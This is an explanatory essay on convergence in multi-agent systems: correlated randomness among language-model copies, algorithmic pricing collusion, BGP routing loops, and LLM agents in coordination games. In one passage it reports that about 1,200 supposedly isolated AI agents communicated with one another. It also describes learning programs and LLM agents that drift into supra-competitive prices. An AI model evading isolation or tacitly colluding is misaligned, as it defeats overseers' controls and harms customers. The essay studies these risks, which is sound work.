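Potentialness is a share of the total, so it can be high even when some agents are in conflict, if other agents have much more at stake. Suppose two agents play matching pennies. A third agent has no effect on them, but earns 20 more from one of its two actions than from the other. The potentialness of the whole game is 0.88, well above the 0.6 threshold, yet the first two agents never settle. A deployer would notice this only by examining those two agents separately.

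A low potentialness score can also be misleading, because the game may still be weakly acyclic. In random games with independent rewards, ten agents and two actions per agent, potentialness is typically about 0.33, and most of the gains circulate. Yet nearly all such games that have a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic.

Weak acyclicity depends only on whether each change is a gain or a loss, not on its size. A game with no pure equilibrium fails the condition whether the agents keep moving for a gain of 0.01 or of 2. If a game has one, the condition doesn't determine how long the agents will take to find it, or whether learners that adjust their probabilities smoothly will find it. In the server example, the condition correctly separates $w = 0.99$ from $w = 1.01$, but a company that can measure agent 1's losses only to within 0.05 could not tell which of the two games its agents are playing.

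## Are deployed AI agents really oblivious to one another?

Even a company that knew exactly which game its agents were playing could not be sure that they would settle, because the guarantees also depend on how the agents learn. The proofs for oblivious agents rest on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What the proofs need it for |
|---|---|
| Agents don't observe each other | Nothing, as it only limits what agents may use |
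| Each agent randomises independently | One agent can move while the others stay put |
| The set of agents is fixed | The agents keep playing the same game |
| Rewards are stable | An equilibrium remains an equilibrium |
| Policies stay fixed between updates | Each agent can measure what its actions earn |
| Agents keep experimenting | They discover better replies |

The first assumption differs from the others because agents that follow simple experimentation would settle just as well with a full log of their rivals' choices, as long as they ignored it. Today's agents would probably use such a log.

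### What agents can see of each other

Many of the agents that companies now use are language models with software that lets them read files, send messages and take other actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted companies about such agents for the Australian government. They found that organisations rarely connect several agents on purpose. But agents working for different people in one organisation may interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents are starting to use companies' customer services.

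A language-model agent can therefore often see traces of other agents, and may infer that they exist. What it does with this information matters for the theory. In the server game, there are three possibilities:

- An agent that **cannot see the others** knows only its own delays.
- An agent that **sees the others but doesn't model them** might read a log of the load on each server and treat it like a weather report. It still fits the theory of stochastic games, because the log can be part of the state. In the prisoner's dilemma with memory, the signal of past cooperation played this role.
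- An agent that **models the others** predicts what they will do next and chooses its action accordingly. The guarantees for oblivious agents don't cover it.

Modelling one another can backfire if the agents all reason alike. Suppose all three agents are on the fast server. If each concludes that the other two are about to leave, all three stay, and if each concludes that the other two will stay, all three leave.

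Modelling the other agents may also change behaviour very little. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour, with a reward if another model gave a different answer. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed choosing something obscure. When the prompt added that the other player was an identical copy, they discussed randomising more often, but the share of matching answers fell by only about two percentage points. These models were not oblivious to the other player, but knowing it was a copy hardly helped them.

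### Two agents and one coin

Agents that cannot see each other may still act alike because they run on the same model. Suppose two agents share a server and would each do better alone, while an identical server stands empty. In every round, each agent switches servers with probability 1/2. If their choices are independent, exactly one of them switches with probability 1/2, so they separate in two rounds on average. If both use the same random draw, they make the same choice every round and never separate.

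The better-reply proof fails here because it assumes independent choices. With a shared coin, the probability that one agent moves alone is zero.

There are many cases in between. If both coins are fair and have correlation $\rho$, the agents make different choices with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. The average number of rounds until they separate is therefore

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho},$$

which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5, and 20 for 0.9.

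Two copies of a model normally draw their answers at random, independently of each other. But given the same input, they draw from the same probabilities, which may be very lopsided. Suppose a model moves with probability 95% in half of all situations and 5% in the other half. Anyone watching one agent would see it move about half the time. Yet two copies in the same situation would make the same choice 90.5% of the time, and would take more than ten rounds on average to choose differently.

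Language models can be this lopsided even when a prompt asks them to be random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to toss a fair coin, and it answered heads 85% of the time. Two agents that each moved only on heads would need about four rounds to separate. When the prompt asked for one answer with probability 70% and another with 30%, the model gave the first answer in all 200 trials, so two agents that chose this way would never separate.

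The problem seems to come partly from training models to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three families of open models, and in each one the versions with this training were worse at random choice than those without it. Some newer models don't have the problem, but their behaviour can depend on details such as language. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses are nearly fair in one language and one-sided in another.

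### How alike are the models' choices?

The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues measures how well agents can avoid giving the same answer. With no reward for matching or differing, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When differing earned a reward, copies matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random, narrowed the gap with people but did not close it.

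In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a GPT model choose repeatedly between two roads. A trip took between 20 and 100 minutes, depending on the share of agents on that road. In one version, each agent saw only its own recent travel times, although the prompt also told it to consider how others might react. About 99% of the agents switched roads every round, and trips took 96 minutes on average. The average would have been 60.8 minutes if each agent had tossed its own fair coin and 100 minutes if all had followed a single coin, so these agents behaved almost as if they were all following the same coin.

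Acting alike helps when agents need to match. In the naming experiment, copies rewarded for giving the same answer did so 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The server game instead requires one agent to act differently from the others.

Some newer models can coordinate with copies of themselves if something distinguishes the copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In games that reward different choices, several smaller open models came close to the worst possible result, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. Two copies that receive identical input and draw their answers separately cannot do better in such a game than independent coin flips. The successful copies must therefore have used some difference in their inputs, probably that one was Player 1 and the other Player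 2. Similarly, *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots that can never occupy different charging bays because they always make the same move at the same time.

Companies could also choose different models. In the naming experiment, pairs of different models that were trying to differ matched only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for copies of the same model. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, which could lead agents to misjudge a server in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

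Other measurements also suggest that mixing models helps only partly. In a simulated prediction market, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of small open models and 0.40 between different models. They convert such correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters,

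$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which for ten agents is 1.4 with copies and 2.2 with different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise reports that a panel of nine models acting as judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used signals inside models to judge how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly. The share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are.

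There is some dispute over how to interpret such results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much independent models would be expected to agree, since difficult questions mislead many of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the similarity in models' open-ended answers comes from answering the same prompt, and that prompting the models differently makes their answers more varied.

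The server agents are stuck if they leave a server together, whether they share a model or merely saw the same delay, but the remedy depends on the cause of the agreement. If the cause is shared information, switching to another model won't help much, though giving the agents different inputs might.

### Agents that have stopped learning

The agents in the proofs change their behaviour when their rewards change. A typical deployed language model doesn't learn in this way, because its parameters stay fixed after training. The road experiment used one date-stamped version of the model throughout. The agents' choices changed from round to round only because each prompt included the agent's road and travel time on the previous five days.

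A deployed agent can therefore adjust in three ways. It can respond to its context, the text the model receives. It can use a memory, which stores notes and adds them to the context later. Or its operator can replace the model with a retrained version.

An agent that responds only to its context is following a rule with finite memory. Five rounds of memory would in principle be enough for agents to settle, since Hart and Mas-Colell's rule needs only two, but that rule also requires agents to see each other's actions and randomise independently. A language model need not follow a rule like theirs. It sees a 40 ms delay as a number in its prompt, and the delay makes the slow server less attractive only if the model interprets it as a drawback. If the models always give the same answer to the same text and the delays have no noise, the agents must eventually settle or enter a loop, because only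 a limited number of histories fit into their contexts.

Exploration phases require stable policies. Fixed parameters provide them only if an agent's context contains nothing that depends on the other agents. Otherwise, the agent's rule stays fixed but its actions still respond to theirs, so what another agent learns about one of its own actions may depend on what it did in earlier rounds.

The companies themselves could act as the learners. Suppose each reviews its agent every three months and, if the other server would be better, has an even chance of switching then or postponing the change. Agents following this better-reply rule took 2.4 rounds on average to settle from the all-fast start, so the companies would need about seven months. But to learn how the other server would have performed, each company would have to send some jobs there as an experiment.

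Fixed models don't reliably experiment on their own or act on what they find. In another version of the road experiment, a daily message named the less crowded road and warned that many drivers might switch to it. About 96% of the agents then took the other road, and this pattern lasted all 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 to 26 minutes by switching. A few agents occasionally switched, but the rest didn't follow.

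Retraining by the model's developer is not a substitute for better replies. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to developers' use of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The rewards come from those tasks, not from delays in the server game, so a new version may do worse in that game than the old one.

A new version can also reach many agents at once, which removes the inertia that the proofs rely on. Companies can't always keep an old version to avoid this. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, and two of their 16 models were no longer available for some of the follow-up experiments. Where several versions remain available, companies could at least switch on different dates.

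### Newcomers and changing goals

The set of agents can change much faster than the models do. Reid and colleagues note that coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task, and that an agent's identity may be short-lived.

In the server game, one newcomer causes little disruption. If a fourth agent arrives when the first three are at equilibrium, at most one further move brings all four to equilibrium, with three on the fast server and one on the slow one. But agents that had to learn from noisy delays needed phases of almost nine days. A helper agent that runs for an hour could not complete one phase, and if other agents came and went every few days, the measurements in a single phase would mix several different games.

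Rewards can also change, because a company can give its agent a new goal by editing a few lines of instructions. In the example with partly opposed interests, the equilibrium disappears when agent 1's dislike of sharing with agent 3 rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The other two companies would see their agents start moving again but would not see the edit that caused it.

### Can operators remove the problem?

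Much of this may not matter if operators keep their agents apart or coordinate them. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which one agent passes a request to another with its full context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Such agents have little opportunity to interfere with each other. A company that runs all the agents on two servers can also assign each agent to a server, which produces an equilibrium immediately.

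Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) accept part of this argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They acknowledge that systems of several advanced agents were still rare and that operators often controlled them tightly, as in automated warehouses. They also expect agents with the same goal to coordinate better as their abilities improve. If such agents can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt, since none has a reason to lie.

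The argument is weaker for agents from different companies. Reid and colleagues emphasise that an organisation's control ends at its own boundary. A shared platform can set rules for everyone who uses it, but on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to assign agents to servers. Companies with conflicting goals may also have reasons to hide or misstate their plans.

Testing each agent separately doesn't solve this. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following a convention they attribute to India. When these two versions shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still fail together, but it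 doesn't show how common such failures are, because the models were old and the conflict was deliberate.

Agents that cannot exchange messages still slow each other down if they share a server, so an operator who wants to isolate them would have to separate their resources as well. Isolation can also fail. Greenblatt (2026), summarising *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI evaluation group METR, reports METR's finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated.

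Correlated choices are easier to fix, because operators don't have to rely on a language model for randomness. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a probability distribution accurately but could not draw from it. An operator could ask the model for probabilities and then use an ordinary random-number generator to choose. Two companies that did this with equal odds would separate their agents in two rounds on average, even if neither knew the other existed.

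## What have pricing algorithms and internet routers done in practice?

Pricing algorithms and internet routers already interact with those of other companies. Each serves its own company's interests, which partly overlap with the others'. Sellers all gain from high prices, but each can gain more by undercutting the rest. Network operators all want traffic to arrive but disagree about which route it should take.

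### Sellers that watch each other

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make, and the programs chose among 15 prices. If sellers cared only about the current round, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, which economists call the competitive level. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.

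Each of these programs saw both prices from the previous round, so it was not oblivious and its policy could respond to a rival's price cut. The programs experimented often at first and less over time.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither pricing program had changed its policy for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after 850,000 rounds on average with medium settings. The programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over the competitive level. In the setting the paper examines most closely, prices became constant in 64% of sessions, alternated between two combinations in 24%, and followed longer cycles in the rest.

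To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this response as punishment, which would make undercutting unprofitable. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned little more than competitive profits.

A replication casts doubt on this interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, froze their policies and tested them. Prices were again high, and they again fell and recovered after a forced price cut. But they did the same after a forced price increase, which helps the rival. In 89% of pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so recovery after a price cut was not evidence of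 a strategy for responding specifically to price cuts.

A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a program could gain 17.5% on average by switching to the best policy against its partner. Each policy was an exact best reply to the other in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had reported equilibrium play in about half of the sessions in their main setting, with an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect replies.

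Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test considered only one-step changes of policy. But Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with each program's optimal strategy, so this may not be the whole explanation. The two studies also trained their programs differently, but the possible gain was still 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule. Policies that have stopped changing may therefore be far from an equilibrium, because programs that no longer experiment don't discover better replies.

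The high prices are undisputed. In the replication they averaged about 1.78, 20% above the competitive level. Under the demand formula used in both papers, 17% of customers buy nothing at that price, compared with 6% at the competitive price. Customers are not agents in this game, so their losses don't affect whether a joint behaviour is an equilibrium. Even if every pair of policies were an exact equilibrium, customers would still be worse off than under competitive prices.

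### Sellers that never see each other

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two sellers that are oblivious, because each sees only its own prices and profits. Both use a standard method of experimenting, the upper-confidence-bound rule. In its basic form, a seller gives each price $p$ the score

$$\bar{\pi}_p + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_p}},$$

where $\bar{\pi}_p$ is its average profit at that price so far, $n_p$ is the number of times it has charged that price, and $t$ is the current round. The second term is a bonus for prices that the seller has rarely tried. In every round, the seller charges the price with the highest score.

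The competitive price in the simulated market was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was between 0.45 and 0.48 when profits were very noisy, and 0.75 when they had little noise.

The sellers end up with high prices because they experiment at the same time. The rule uses chance only to break ties, so two sellers that have seen the same profits calculate the same scores and switch prices in the same round. Noise would give them different evidence, and they would stop switching together. Hansen and colleagues prove that with two prices and no noise, both sellers charge the same price from the third round on, and the share of rounds in which they charge the low price falls to zero.

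Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma can be read as a game between two sellers who each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 0.5 if both charge the high price and 0.2 if both charge the low price, but a seller that undercuts the other earns 0.8. Suppose both try the high price in the first round and the low price in the second. From then on they always choose the same price, so the high price seems to earn 0.5 and the low price only 0.2. By round 10,000, each has charged the low price only about 160 times, and neither has discovered that it could earn 0.8 by undercutting the other.

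Sellers that used simple experimentation would spend nearly all their time at the game's only equilibrium, where both charge B. This guarantee doesn't cover the sellers in Hansen and colleagues' study, because those sellers' experiments are not independent. When the two sellers instead tried a random price in 1% of rounds, the median price fell to about 0.41.

Independent experiments don't always prevent high prices, however. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse Q-learners without memory that experiment at random times. In one of their games, which has the same structure as the pricing problem, both agents earn 3.6 if both choose the high price and 2 if both choose the low one. If they differ, the one with the low price earns 3.8 and the other 1.8. The agents can then go through the following cycle:

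1. Both charge the high price, and each learns that it pays about 3.6.
2. One seller tries the low price, earns 3.8 and switches to it. The other now earns only 1.8 at the high price, so it soon switches too.
3. Both earn 2 at the low price, so their estimates of its value fall. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates of its value stay high and become out of date.
4. Both sellers' estimates for the low price fall below those for the high price at about the same time. Both return to the high price, and the cycle starts again.

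Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates are linked because each agent's profit depends on what both agents do. A continuous-time model predicts that, if the agents start with the same estimates, this cycle can occur whenever the share of random choices is below 67%. With 10% random choices, the formula implies that agents in the cycle charge the high price about 99% of the time.

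The cycle disappears if agents correct their estimates for all prices equally fast, which they could do if they had the payoff vector. Simple experimentation also avoids the problem, because an agent compares a new price with what it has just been earning instead of with an old estimate.

Another way to break the cycle is to have sellers update at different times. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*) simulated two sellers that change prices at random moments, and varied the chance that both change at the same time. When sellers without memory never updated at the same time, their profits were close to the competitive level.

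The last step of the cycle fails if only one seller can move at a time. That seller returns to the high price alone and earns 1.8, so its estimate for the high price falls and it goes back to the low one. To check this, Conjeaud and colleagues let two learners update together 100,000 times before making them update separately. The learners then stopped coordinating and charged the low price most of the time.

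When each seller could see the other's current price, profits stayed high even if the sellers never updated together. When each saw only the other's average price since its own last update, profits were again high only if they updated at the same time. Each setting was run only ten times, but the results suggest that a platform could reduce the risk of high prices by publishing average prices instead of current ones.

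Randomised timing brings the sellers to an equilibrium, as it does the server agents. But both sellers earn less at the equilibrium and would prefer to stay coupled, so whether independent updates are desirable depends on whose interests count.

### Evidence from real markets

Hansen and colleagues also examined the prices of 830 products on Amazon. For many products, the prices of the top two sellers were either almost unrelated or moved almost in step. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, these two sellers also charged more relative to their competitors, as the theory predicts for markets with little noise. But Hansen and colleagues don't claim that coupling caused the pattern, and their data don't show which sellers used algorithms or how their costs changed.

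Petrol prices provide evidence about timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices at the same time once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies associate this rule with higher prices and tacit collusion, although its effects have long been disputed. Germany's policy, which also made petrol prices more transparent but did not require simultaneous changes, increased competition. The comparison is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because human managers can also coordinate more easily if everyone changes prices on a known schedule.

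Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in how they set prices, and found that it raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. The study doesn't show whether the programs learned to respond to each other or became coupled.

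They probably didn't learn from scratch the way the Q-learners did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that petrol prices change about once an hour. At that speed, the 850,000 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would take 97 years. The same paper reports that neural-network learners can reach collusive prices much faster, though they did so in only some runs.

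A company could instead train its program in a simulation and then use it in a real market, where it would compete with programs it had not trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by matching programs from different training runs after they had stopped learning. The programs' prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with their original partners, but only 13% of the way with new ones. Calvano and colleagues had also found that new pairs lost most of their extra profit, but regained part of it when the programs went on learning.

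*Artificial Collusion* makes the related criticism that competitors in the usual experiments start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and keep it even though another pricing rule would earn more. Companies might need an explicit agreement to coordinate this closely. However, companies that buy the same software might match each other's settings without one, so the criticism is weaker for a market with one dominant software supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices.

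Agents based on language models don't have to learn pricing by trial and error. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices were. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests that the long training times of Q-learners are not a reliable protection against such prices.

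### How networks can disagree for ever

The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to find routes to one another. Each network announces to its neighbours the route it uses to reach a destination. Each neighbour then picks the available route that its own policy ranks highest and announces that choice in turn. These policies are private and may reflect cost, speed or business relations.

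*Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) models this process as a game in which networks make best replies at different times and with partial information. The rule is uncoupled, since a network sees which routes its neighbours chose but doesn't know why. The networks are not oblivious, because they respond directly to what others announce.

Some combinations of policies never settle. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to the same destination. A would rather send its traffic through B, provided that B then uses its own direct link. B feels the same way about C, and C about A. None of them accepts a route through both of the others. Suppose A already sends through B, and the other two send directly:

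| A's route | B's route | C's route | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| through B | direct | direct | B switches to its preferred route, through C |
| through B | through C | direct | A's route has become too long, so A goes back to its direct link |
| direct | through C | direct | C switches to its preferred route, through A |
| direct | through C | through A | B's route has become too long, so B goes back to its direct link |
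| direct | direct | through A | A switches to its preferred route, through B |
| through B | direct | through A | C's route has become too long, so C goes back to its direct link |

The sixth change returns the networks to the combination in the first row. Only one network would gain by changing at each step, so it makes no difference which moves first. The two remaining combinations, in which all three send directly or all three send through a neighbour, aren't stable either. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, so it can't be weakly acyclic.

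This is the same conflict as in Jordan's game, where each of three agents wants to choose differently from the next. Each network prefers its direct link exactly when the next network is not using its own. In a ring of four networks, every second one could send directly and none would have a reason to switch, but no such arrangement exists for three.

Each policy in the ring is reasonable by itself, and any two of the networks could settle if the third kept its route fixed. But the policies are private, so no single network's engineers can see the whole problem. An engineer at A would see B's route appear and disappear without knowing what B and C prefer.

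Craig Labovitz and colleagues reported measurements in 2000 showing that, after a fault, routers on the real internet could switch between alternative routes for tens of minutes before settling on new ones. The switching eventually stopped, so it shows slow convergence rather than a permanent conflict like the one above.

### Rules that let routing settle

A small change of policy fixes the ring. Suppose A still prefers to send through B, but now does so whichever route B uses, and the other two change their policies in the same way. If all three start with direct links, A switches to sending through B, and B switches to sending through C. C prefers to send through A, but its traffic would then loop, so it keeps its direct link. All three are now at an equilibrium.

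There are three such equilibria, one for each network that could end up using its direct link. If the networks change routes one at a time, they always reach an equilibrium within two moves. But if they all switch at the same time, their routes form a loop and no traffic arrives. If they then all return to their direct links together, the process can repeat, much like the server agents' oscillation.

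*Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) explains that, by a general theorem, the protocol cannot guarantee convergence under every possible timing if there is more than one stable set of routes. The theorem considers the worst case, but random delays would make a permanent oscillation in this example very unlikely. *Dynamics on Games* (2019) gives an exact condition for guaranteed convergence when each network ranks routes only by the next network on them, as in this example.

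The best-known rules for stable routing are based on who pays whom. Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford showed in 2001 that routes settle if networks follow three of them:

- A network prefers routes through its paying customers to all other routes.
- It tells only its customers about routes that go through its own providers or through peers, which are networks that exchange traffic with it for free.
- No network is indirectly its own provider, so following payments from customer to provider never leads back to the start.

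Suppose the destination is a paying customer of A, B and C. Under the first rule, A can prefer the route through B to its direct link only if B is also its customer. For the same reason, C must be B's customer, and A must be C's. But then A would indirectly be its own provider, which the third rule forbids, so the conflict in the ring cannot arise.

Networks have good reason to follow the first two rules without a central authority, because they earn money on traffic sent through a customer and pay for traffic sent through a provider. A network that breaks these rules for reasons such as speed or security may reintroduce the risk of oscillation for others.

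Even without such strict rules, some routing games are weakly acyclic, and a pure equilibrium can be found efficiently in them. A small example is the three-node network from Fabrikant and colleagues, in which the order of moves determines whether a cycle ends.

Restrictions could also help AI agents with conflicting goals. In the server example with partly opposed interests, no equilibrium exists if agent 1 loses 1.1 by sharing with agent 3, because agent 3 keeps following agent 1. Suppose the platform assigns agent 3 permanently to one server. Agent 1 then takes the other server, agent 2 joins agent 3, and neither agent 1 nor agent 2 wants to move again. They reach this arrangement from any start in at most three better replies. Agent 3 would gain by moving to agent 1's server, but the restriction prevents it.

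## Do language-model agents settle in experiments?

Nobody has written down the rule by which a language model reacts to other agents, so researchers have to observe models playing games. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) is the standard reference. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 kinds of two-agent game for ten rounds each, and every agent saw the reward table and the full history. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected once, even if the partner was a script that cooperated from then on. This behaviour is stable because defecting is always the better reply in a single round.

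GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where both agents want to match but each prefers a different option. It failed to take turns with a scripted partner that alternated. In the same game, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that agents running on Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while those running on Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to coordinate.

Agents in these games saw each other's choices, so the results provide little evidence about oblivious agents. The same is true of most experiments with language models.

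### Agents that want to match

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether larger groups can agree on a convention. In each round they paired 24 copies of a model at random, and both members of a pair picked a name from a short list. A match added 100 points, a mismatch subtracted 50, and each agent remembered its last five interactions, according to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). The groups reliably converged on one name. In a version with two names, every group that had agreed on one kept using it, except those running on Llama 3.1 70B.

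If a share $s$ of the other agents uses a name, using it earns $150s-50$ points on average. The more popular name is therefore always the better reply, and agents can all switch to it at once without harming coordination. With only two names, an agent can also infer its partner's choice from its own reward, so these agents learned little beyond what they could have inferred from their own rewards. This is good evidence that copies of one model can settle when all are rewarded for matching.

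Group size can affect which name the agents settle on. *In Search of Machine Normativity* summarises simulations by Flint and colleagues in which small groups settled on different names in different runs. Above a threshold size, every group that agreed chose the same name, even in some cases where the other name would also have been stable.

### Agents that need to spread out

Four experiments come closer to the oblivious case, because at least one version of each hid the other agents' individual choices. One is the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues. Agents also chose routes in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025). *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the minority game, in which agents win by picking the side that fewer others pick. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group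 Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), agents each named a number and tried to make the total match a hidden target.

| Experiment | Models | Agents | Rounds | What each agent saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 60 | own road and travel time on the last five days | cycled |
| Goodyear and colleagues | GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | own route and payoff in all rounds | depended on the prompt |
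| Chong and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 11 | 100 | winning side, own choice and payoff in the last three rounds | did not settle |
| Maini and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 to 17 | up to 15 per game | own number and the group's error | often overshot |

On the second day of one run of the two-road game, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. All 29 left the slower road and 19 of the 21 stayed on the faster one, so 48 agents shared a road on the third day. From then on, nearly all the agents switched roads every day.

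Ezaki and colleagues gave the same kind of record to simple learning programs. These programs estimated each road's travel time from their own trips and chose partly at random, usually taking the road that seemed faster. They stayed close to an even split, so the information itself was not the problem.

Goodyear and colleagues found that the format of the record can matter more than its content. In their first game, each agent chose one of two routes and lost 210 points plus 10 for every agent on that route, so nine agents on each is an equilibrium. When the prompt contained the whole conversation so far, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, only about 15% of the agents were on the less used route. When the prompt contained a short summary of past rounds, the share averaged about 40%, close to the 41% expected if each agent had tossed a coin. Agents given summaries also moved closer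 to equilibrium over the 40 rounds, and they switched routes less when they saw only their own choices than when they saw everyone's.

The second game added a third route that was never worse than the other two, whatever the other agents did. When language-model agents saw a summary of only their own choices and payoffs, an average of 15.9 of the 18 took it. The average was 14.8 for people in an earlier laboratory experiment and 13.8 for EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns from its own rewards. This is the clearest success for agents that saw only their own rewards, but the game is easy because an agent can find the best route without coordinating with anyone. Stable outcomes can also be bad. In this game, each agent pays 360 if all 18 take the third route and 300 if they split evenly between the other two.

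In the minority game, each agent on the smaller side earns 1 and each agent on the larger side loses 1. With 11 agents, every split of six to five is a pure equilibrium, because an agent that leaves the losing side turns the other side into the majority. If agents switch sides one at a time, each only when it gains by switching, they reach such a split within five moves. The average payoff there is −0.09, whereas agents choosing by independent coin tosses would average −0.25. Groups made up entirely of Gemini Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, about the same as coin tosses. Those made up entirely of the stronger Gemini Pro averaged −0.40, because its copies tended to pick the same side.

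None of these agents was fully oblivious. The prompts explained the rules and gave the number of players. A driver that knew the cost formula could calculate from its own delay how many others were on its road. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) comes closer by hiding the game's description, so agents had to learn by trial and error. Without additional training, their joint behaviour trended only slightly towards equilibrium.

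### Agents with conflicting interests

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saw each other's past actions. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one called Harmony, in which the agents' interests agree. In Harmony, action A earns an agent 5 or 3 points and action B earns 1 or 0, so A is better whatever the partner does.

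Even there, some models never settled. Of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 agents that could not exchange messages, 591 switched between A and B every round. Most of these pairs switched in step, so each agent averaged 2.5 points instead of 5. Lorè and colleagues suggest that such models may simply tend not to repeat their last answer. If so, these agents would keep switching in almost any game, whether or not it is weakly acyclic.

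Agents changed action less often when they could send each other a short, non-binding message before each round, which oblivious agents cannot do. Across all games and models, the share that changed action from one round to the next fell from 64% to 19%.

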